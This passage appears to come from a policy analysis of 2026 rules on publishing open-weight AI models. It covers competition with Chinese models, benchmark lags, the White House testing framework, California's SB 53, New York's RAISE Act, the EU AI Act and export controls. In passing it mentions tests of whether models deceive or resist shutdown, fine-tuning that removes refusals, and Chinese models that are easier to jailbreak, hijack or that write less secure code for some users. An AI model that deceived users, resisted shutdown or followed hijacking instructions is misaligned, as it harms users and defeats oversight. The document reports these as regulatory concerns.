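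Requiring tests of altered copies would be less useful in other areas. Amodei also wants alignment tests, which can show whether the published version deceives people or resists shutdown. But a user who fine-tunes the model may change that behavior for better or worse, so the results are weak evidence about the copies people will eventually run.

A legal pass mark is harder to justify at present. Without a standard procedure, two competent testers could alter the same model and reach different conclusions, and a company could be unable to release its model because of the settings the tester chose. A regulator could at least treat every developer alike by fixing the tasks, budget and comparison models in advance. It would still have to judge how much danger is acceptable, with a wide margin of error.

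Requiring a developer to guarantee that nobody can remove its model's safeguards would be the least workable demand. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make this slow and expensive. A law could reasonably require a developer to filter information about biological weapons out of its training data, or to explain why it didn't. Nobody has yet found an equivalent filter for hacking that would leave the model useful to defenders.

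## Would strict rules hand the open-model market to China?

Chinese companies already lead the market for open-weight models, and they took the lead when the United States had almost no binding rules on publishing weights. Strict rules could still make it harder for American companies to catch up. The July letter puts this worry in a few words, warning that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

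1. Developers want models they can download.
2. If American ones are scarce, late or weak, developers adopt Chinese ones.
3. Widespread adoption of Chinese models costs the United States influence, security or revenue.
4. Strict regulation would make American open-weight models scarcer, later or weaker.

There is good evidence that developers want open models and will use Chinese ones. The evidence is mixed on how much this hurts the United States, and weakest on whether regulation is the cause.

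### Demand for open models

Much of the interest in open models comes from their lower cost. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. A company with bills like that has reason to try a model whose weights are free, even if it still has to pay for computing. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September was three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

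Some of the apparent demand for open models is unrelated to openness. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. The weights weren't public yet, so these customers wanted an ordinary hosted service.

American businesses still mostly rent closed models. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' production use of AI through APIs, which let software send requests to a hosted model. The figure probably leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. The article's author works at Reflection AI, which sees this concentration as a reason to invest in open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will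 gain ground in repetitive tasks, such as routine office work.

### How Chinese models took the lead

The most detailed adoption figures come from The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. It collected daily download counts from Hugging Face for six leading publishers. By August 2025, total downloads of the American models and of the Chinese models had each reached about 300 million, and the Chinese total was growing faster. In September, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most-used family.

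Download counts are a rough measure. An automated system may fetch the same files every day, while a hosting company may fetch them once and serve a million people. The number of new models people make by fine-tuning is more informative, because each takes some work. Llama's share of these fell from nearly 50% in the autumn of 2024 to 15% a year later. Qwen alone accounted for more than 40% of the language models appearing each month.

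These figures stop in autumn 2025, before any of the large American releases of 2026. A more recent sign comes from *Open Language Models*, a lecture Lambert gave at Harvard on October 22 (Lambert, 2026). His timeline of key open-weight models includes two American models out of four for 2024, one out of six for 2025, and none out of four for 2026. He chose the models himself, but he has long followed American open models closely and has no obvious reason to leave them out.

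The number of American companies using Chinese models is harder to determine, because a company can run one on its own servers without telling anyone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes their use as widespread. Researchers now depend on these models too. The ATOM Project found that American work on one popular training method, which rewards a model for answers a computer can check, relied largely on Qwen.

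So developers did switch to Chinese models when those models improved. They also switched because Qwen and other Chinese models had simpler licences than Llama.

### The gap in capability

On December 3, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones. His method uses a general index of ability:

lag at release = date the weights became public − first date a publicly available closed model reached the same score

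| Model | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

A model's lag grows every day after its release. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo was 177 days behind. Meta's best open model was much closer to the frontier in 2024 than Amazon's is now.

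Ergo has nevertheless passed Kimi K3, the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in July. On Raschka's index, a closed model had matched Kimi K3's score by late April, but no closed model matched Ergo's until June.

Other estimates of the overall gap are somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

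### Ergo and the other American attempts

Amazon released Ergo on December 1 after building its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). Ergo's licence lets people modify the model, redistribute it and use it in commercial products if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. Amazon also sells hosted access for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

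On Amazon's private software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6. Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. Chinese models have competed largely on price, so Ergo's lower cost may matter to customers as much as its higher score.

Kimi led on most of the public tests that Amazon reported. The table shows three of them, including AutomationBench-AA, which an independent leaderboard ran.

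| Open-weight model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | GDPval-AA (professional work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 63.3 | 73.3 | 89.0 |
| Ergo (US) | 46.2 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 30.1 | 57.8 | 86.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US) | 12.9 | 45.6 | 88.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 5.1 | 49.7 | 86.3 |
| Beam (US) | 4.5 | 48.5 | 81.9 |
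| Nemotron 3 Ultra (US) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 78.7 |

The lead of Chinese open models over American ones varies greatly by task. Several American models score within three points of Kimi on GDPval-AA, so a company whose work resembles the tasks in that benchmark could choose one without giving up much. A company that needs a model to complete hard programming tasks without human help has only one American option, released in December.

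Nvidia's Nemotron models score poorly on these tests, but Lambert notes that Nvidia releases a good deal of their training data, which makes them more useful for research than most rivals. In November 2025, the ATOM Project called Nvidia arguably the leading American publisher of open models. Reflection released its first model, Beam, 11 months later, and it scored close to Meta's on two of the three tests.

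### What Chinese adoption costs the United States

The argument about influence depends on what else a customer buys. Sharma compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecom business. Chinese companies give away the weights, then sell the technology around them, which leaves the customer dependent on the whole package. A downloaded model creates less dependence than a telephone network because nobody can switch it off. But models become outdated quickly, and a company that has built its software around Qwen will probably consider the next Qwen first when it needs a replacement.

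Some evidence also suggests that Chinese models have security problems. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites independent tests that found these models much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and easier to hijack, meaning that an outsider can make them follow hostile instructions. It also reports that several of them write less secure code for some users than for others. Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps the data from the Chinese government but doesn't fix insecure code the model writes.

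Lost revenue is the weakest of the three concerns. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can all host Chinese open-weight models, so an American company may earn the money when an American customer uses one. Labs that sell closed models do lose sales to Chinese open models, but they would also lose sales to free American ones. Supporters of American open models therefore have to rely mainly on the arguments about influence and security.

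### Did rules cause the American shortfall?

The timing suggests that strict American rules didn't cause China's gains. Chinese models caught up with American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By then, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order in January, and the AI Action Plan was encouraging American companies to publish weights. Chinese publishers kept releasing models even though they had to follow Beijing's content rules.

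Business choices explain China's gains in the open-model market better than regulation does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by controlling access to their best models, as the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out. The Manhattan Institute blames irregular American releases, which make it hard for developers to plan. It says that the leading laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. Meta had been the main exception, but it published no major open model between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark Open in October 2026.

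Amazon could also profit from AI without a strong open model of its own. It had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, which in return promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The ATOM Project estimated in 2025 that the United States needed several clusters of at least 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to lead in open models. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting one 10,000-chip cluster for a year would cost about $263 million. A million-dollar safety study like the one OpenAI simulated for gpt-oss would add 0.4% to that bill, so testing is not the main expense for a company training at this scale.

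Fear of future rules may have had some effect that isn't visible in the dates. Meta objected strongly to SB 1047, and a board deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will consider what the law might require when the model is finished. But the threat of regulation evidently didn't stop Meta, Amazon, Reflection and Thinking Machines, which all published large models in the second half of 2026, during the loudest debate about restrictions so far.

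### What a strict rule could do now

Strict rules could deepen the shortfall even if they didn't cause it. So few American companies publish strong open models that losing one could make a large difference. Without Ergo, the best American open-model score would fall from 46.2 to 12.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 70.0 to 49.7 on AutomationBench-AA.

The damage from a rule would depend on its design. For his voluntary stage, Hassabis proposed testing models for up to 30 days before release. If Amazon had started a 30-day test only after finishing Ergo, the model would have been about 205 days behind instead of 175. Some of the testing could overlap with final training, which would shorten the delay. A 30-day delay would be a real handicap against Moonshot, though smaller than the existing gap.

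Letting regulators block releases could hurt American competitiveness much more. If American publishers couldn't release weights above a fixed level of ability but Moonshot could, Chinese open models would keep improving while American ones stayed at the limit. The harm would be greatest if regulators set the limit below the level of models people could already download, because American publishers would then lose customers and the rule would prevent very little misuse.

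The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June gave a small preview of how foreign developers might respond to strict rules. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare sees all three as responses to the restrictions. The restrictions did give foreign companies something to advertise, but they can't have caused Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, because a model like that takes more than a day to train.

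Customers who lost access to new American models wouldn't all turn to Chinese ones, either. Some would stay with a closed service, and others could choose Mistral's Large 4, which scores higher than Muse Spark Open on all three tests in the table.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei worries most about China building the most powerful models and considers it irrelevant whether they are open, so he thinks the argument over the open-model market focuses on the wrong competition. He argues that because of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power), China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, since it can't make enough of its own. Distillation, in his view, lets Chinese laboratories get within a few months of the frontier, but not past it. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

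CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also sees computing power as the deciding factor, since Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American suppliers can. If the controls worked, they would slow Kimi and Qwen as well as any secret military model. American publishers of open models would then benefit without needing an exemption from safety rules.

One reply is that chip controls may encourage what they are meant to prevent. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's system of incentives for acquiring AI by deepening the dependence that drives it. This is a reason to expect more Chinese effort, but that wouldn't produce more chips right away.

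A better reply is that openness helps China cope with its shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to that shortage, which also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to optimize for. Moonshot, for example, couldn't serve all its customers in July, but once it had published Kimi K3's weights, companies elsewhere could run the model on their own chips. China can therefore win users abroad without the computing power to serve them, so openness is relevant to a contest over chips.

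Amodei could accept that and still hold his main point, because a large share of Hugging Face downloads wouldn't give Beijing the strongest military model. The letter's signatories mostly worry that businesses and researchers will build on Chinese technology instead of American. The United States could have the strongest military model and still lose those users. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the frontier models the United States has bet on could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

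### Is China closing its own models?

The competitiveness argument assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models, but Beijing has been considering whether they should. Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in early July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with a ban on public release among the options. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts this report with a speech nine days later in which President Xi Jinping encouraged open source.

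On October 16, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and restrict others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would include core technology for large models trained on key sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve national defense. Models trained on less sensitive but "important" data would face restrictions whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

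The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the exemption protects past releases more than future ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already public, while Moonshot might need a licence to upload a successor that contained restricted technology. The controls don't cover API access, so a Chinese company could find it easier to serve foreign customers from its own machines than to give them the weights.

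Observers disagree about what Beijing intends. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October paper by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what that would mean for countries seeking control over their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is letting the releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry presented the revision as routine.

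So far, the releases have continued. Within a week of the draft, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, less than three weeks after the draft. Predictions of a Chinese crackdown have been wrong before. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have expected one since DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

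Chinese companies may close their models for other reasons. By April, some had begun keeping their newest weights private, and The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a prediction that they won't be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away. DeepSeek's new risk policy could also stop it from publishing its strongest models.

If the best Chinese models become closed, strict American rules would no longer hand China the market for the most capable open models. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, sees Chinese restrictions as a chance for the United States to spread its own technology. An American rule that blocked models like Ergo would waste that chance. It would mainly benefit American laboratories that keep their models closed, because customers who wanted a frontier model would have to rent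 one.

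## What do current rules require of an American company that publishes weights?

No federal rule requires an American company to test a model before publishing its weights. California has required developers of the largest models to disclose some safety information since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier duties on any company that offers a model there, and its strictest tier starts at a tenth of California's computing threshold.

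### The June order

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing program. They had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A developer could then ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

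The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even though Amodei's case for testing is strongest for biology.

The order also states that its testing section doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. That wording covers open weights, but it limits only the testing program. It did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later, and it wouldn't protect a publisher of weights from similar controls.

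A separate section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It applies to people who misuse a model, whether open or closed, and adds no duty for the publisher.

### The August framework

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that implements it does. Officials completed the framework by August 1 and showed it to selected companies on August 4. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models and asks only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities to submit them for government review. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), the text adds that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release.

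Even a closed developer may have trouble telling whether the framework covers its model. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part.

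The review requires a company to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access for up to 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

The review is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. OpenAI had already delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. The exemption therefore helps a company like Amazon, which might otherwise have felt pressure to wait a month before posting Ergo.

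### Why officials left open models out

The White House gave no public explanation at the time, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offered two. The first is that a government review would be ineffective because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. That is a good reason to doubt a test of safeguards, but the government's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Hacking ability matters more when users can remove the safeguards, and a bad result could keep the weights private only if the test happens before release.

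The second explanation, which Tech Brew considered more likely, is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. This fits what National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference on the day of the company briefings, where he spoke alongside the chief executive of Reflection AI. He said the government wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He called open source vital for startups and developers who might otherwise lack access to advanced systems.

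Cairncross also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a flexible arrangement for exchanging information with companies. But the August framework is already flexible and voluntary, so his argument is not a reason for the framework to include closed models and leave out open ones.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Huang, a leading supporter of open models, therefore had access to the president, but the meeting doesn't show that he asked for the exemption or obtained it.

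### Reactions and a possible reversal

Most early criticism was about secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only selected companies would know its details. Some people in the industry told Mitchell that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, while others expected it to develop with the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw no good reason to hide how the program works.

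Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories.

Exempt companies have reason to care about this too. Suppose a startup offers a new model through its own service and publishes the weights two weeks later, roughly as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The model is closed for those two weeks, so the startup can't tell whether the exemption applies without reading the definition.

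Some critics thought the exemption would help China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, as saying it could boost Chinese open-source companies. This seems doubtful for the open-model market, since the exemption spares Moonshot's closest American competitors a delay. The exemption might help Chinese companies indirectly, because closed American models could reach customers up to 30 days later. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary program for American developers was never the right tool for Kimi K3.

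The exemption may not last. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open models to the framework. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the framework could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on September 10, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether officials had added them. A frontier-level threshold might still exempt Ergo, because Raschka's index put it 175 days behind the best closed models at release.

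### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the same developer uses for later fine-tuning or other major changes. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

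Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

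A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

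SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models, but its drafters evidently had them in mind. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The safety framework it requires has to address theft only of *unreleased* weights. The law thus avoids the conflict with open release that Anthropic's June proposal creates.

SB 53 doesn't let California stop a release, and developers choose their own tests and limits. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If Meta's framework promised to test maliciously fine-tuned copies before every open release, Meta would break the law by skipping that test. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way but didn't commit to doing so again. If it put that commitment in its framework, SB 53 would make it enforceable. Because these promises are binding, cautious lawyers also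 have a reason to keep them vague.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, but not from smaller ones, which still have reporting duties. That is little compared with the cost of training a covered model, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

SB 53 keeps a version of SB 1047's exclusion for public information. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A publisher therefore still can't exclude a risk because Kimi K3.1 Pro provides similar information.

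### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced most of this approach with one close to California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

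New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

The AI Alliance opposed RAISE in 2025 partly because it feared liability for what other people did with a model. The amended law largely addresses that objection, since it penalizes developers for failing to publish, report or tell the truth, not merely because someone else misused their model. Someone harmed by a modified copy could still sue the publisher under ordinary negligence law.

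Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit, so OpenAI offered it to Massachusetts legislators as an alternative to more frequent testing. This kind of audit suits open-weight publishers better than most forms of supervision after release, because the auditor can still examine the company's own records and decisions after strangers have copied the model. But the auditor can't tell the state what those strangers are doing with it.

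### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a national rule, or forbid them without putting anything in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

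The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law covers biased decisions about people, so even a victory might not weaken California's disclosure rules for frontier models.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would suspend certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). State rules were still a patchwork in early December, and the midterm elections alone won't change that, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) in Lawfare. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which Smith thinks could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

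A federal override of state AI laws would change less for American publishers of open weights than the lobbying over it suggests. Most of their models were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so California's and New York's rules don't apply to them. Publishers that offer their models in Europe would still have to follow the EU's AI Act.

### The European Union's AI Act

A company in California can be subject to the EU's AI Act without an office in Europe. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as on the European market if people there can download it from a public repository. A publisher can exclude Europe in its licence, in which case a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes over the publisher's duties.

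The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models already on the market when the rules took effect, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines generally count a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations, a threshold low enough to include almost any model in this dispute.

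A developer of such a model has four basic duties. It must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open models are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, but not from the duties on copyright and training data.

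To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's definition, the exemption doesn't require the training code. But the guidelines rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Muse Spark Open would probably fail this condition, because Meta's licence requires large companies to get permission. Ai2's OLMo should meet it.

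The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model has all the basic duties, however free the licence is. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

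Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a startup with $20 million in revenue, 3% would be only $600,000, so the maximum would be €15 million, most of a year's revenue. A regulator would have to set a proportionate fine, but the startup's investors would still notice the maximum.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show that it does in some other way.

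### Two models under the rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and only 9% of the threshold in California and New York.

A company of any size that publishes weights under a free enough licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

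A second model has 400 billion active weights and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This much training compute is almost ten times the EU threshold, so the publisher loses the open-model exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties. The model is 4% short of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but later training counts too, and another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it past. The size of the company doesn't make much difference until the model crosses California's threshold.

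| Total training | Startup | Company with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | EU: copyright policy and training-data summary | The same |
| 9.6 × 10²⁵ | EU: all basic and systemic-risk duties | The same |
| Just above 10²⁶ | The same EU duties; in California, a release report and incident reports | The same EU duties; in California, also a safety framework and risk summaries, with penalties; similar duties in New York from 2027 |

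At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, computing would cost about $9 million for the smaller model and $96 million for the larger one. A startup that can afford the larger model can probably afford some testing. The case is harder for a model just over the EU threshold, such as Inkling. At about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, its computing would cost roughly $11 million at that price, but it would bring the same duties as a model trained with nine times as much computing.

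The EU threshold also becomes outdated as models improve. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, although much stronger models are now free to download.

### When someone fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning the larger model on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.00025% of the computation used in its original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the change uses more than a third of the original computation. For this model, that would mean training on about 13 trillion more tokens. In California, someone becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

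The user therefore has no duties under either set of model rules, whether the purpose is summarizing contracts or writing malware. This is sensible for the many businesses that adapt open models, because they could not afford a safety evaluation for each version. But the thresholds also don't cover the cheap changes that worry safety researchers most. Criminal law still applies to an attack, and a company that builds the model into a product may have other duties under the AI Act.

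### Duties that fit open release badly

Incident reporting is the clearest mismatch between the rules and open weights, because a publisher can't see what people do with downloaded copies. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a publisher that never finds out doesn't break the law by not reporting it, but the state gets no report from it. Hosting companies such as Together AI can see more, but the reporting duty falls on the developer. California also lets members of the public report incidents, which could fill part of the gap.

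The EU's cybersecurity duty makes sense before release, when a thief could take a model that the developer hasn't finished testing, but it has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. The code of practice partly allows for this by waiving its security commitments for models less capable than one whose weights are already public.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Amazon could remove Ergo's files and close its hosted service, but it couldn't retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The duty to notify may be more useful, because a developer can calculate in advance how much computation training will use and may have to notify the Commission months before the weights are ready to publish.

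## What could the law do to stop a release, or to protect one?

Export control is the federal government's most readily available tool for stopping an American company from publishing weights, but the regulations mostly don't cover published models. A new licensing law would face a First Amendment challenge with an uncertain outcome. Several proposals would instead give open developers money, computing resources or legal protection. Most of these proposals don't settle who is liable when a stranger modifies a model and uses it in a crime, a question that has worried publishers since SB 1047.

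### Why export law mostly spares published weights

The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). But the regulations generally don't cover "published" technology, which anyone can get and pass on without restriction. A company that may need a licence to export a jet engine can therefore export a textbook about jet engines without one.

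Whether a model counts as published depends partly on its licence. Microsoft told the Commerce Department in 2024 that a model had to be available "without limitation on distribution" to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). It asked the government to use terms like "open source" in line with that standard, to avoid restricting open models by accident. Ai2's OLMo should easily qualify. Muse Spark Open is less certain because of Meta's terms for large companies, but it may still qualify because those terms limit use more than copying.

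In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule created the first general export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). Companies could not send these models' weights to China or Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in a favored group of nations could store the weights, and only in highly secure data centers, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

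The rule exempted published weights. The LessWrong essay *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the official reason, that the benefits of letting companies publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for a later administration to decide otherwise. The Tech Policy Press article *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a more practical reason, that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

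The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This makes sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that one company could loosen the controls on other companies' closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

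In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The control on weights was still unenforced in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, so it never stopped an American release.

### The order to Anthropic as a precedent

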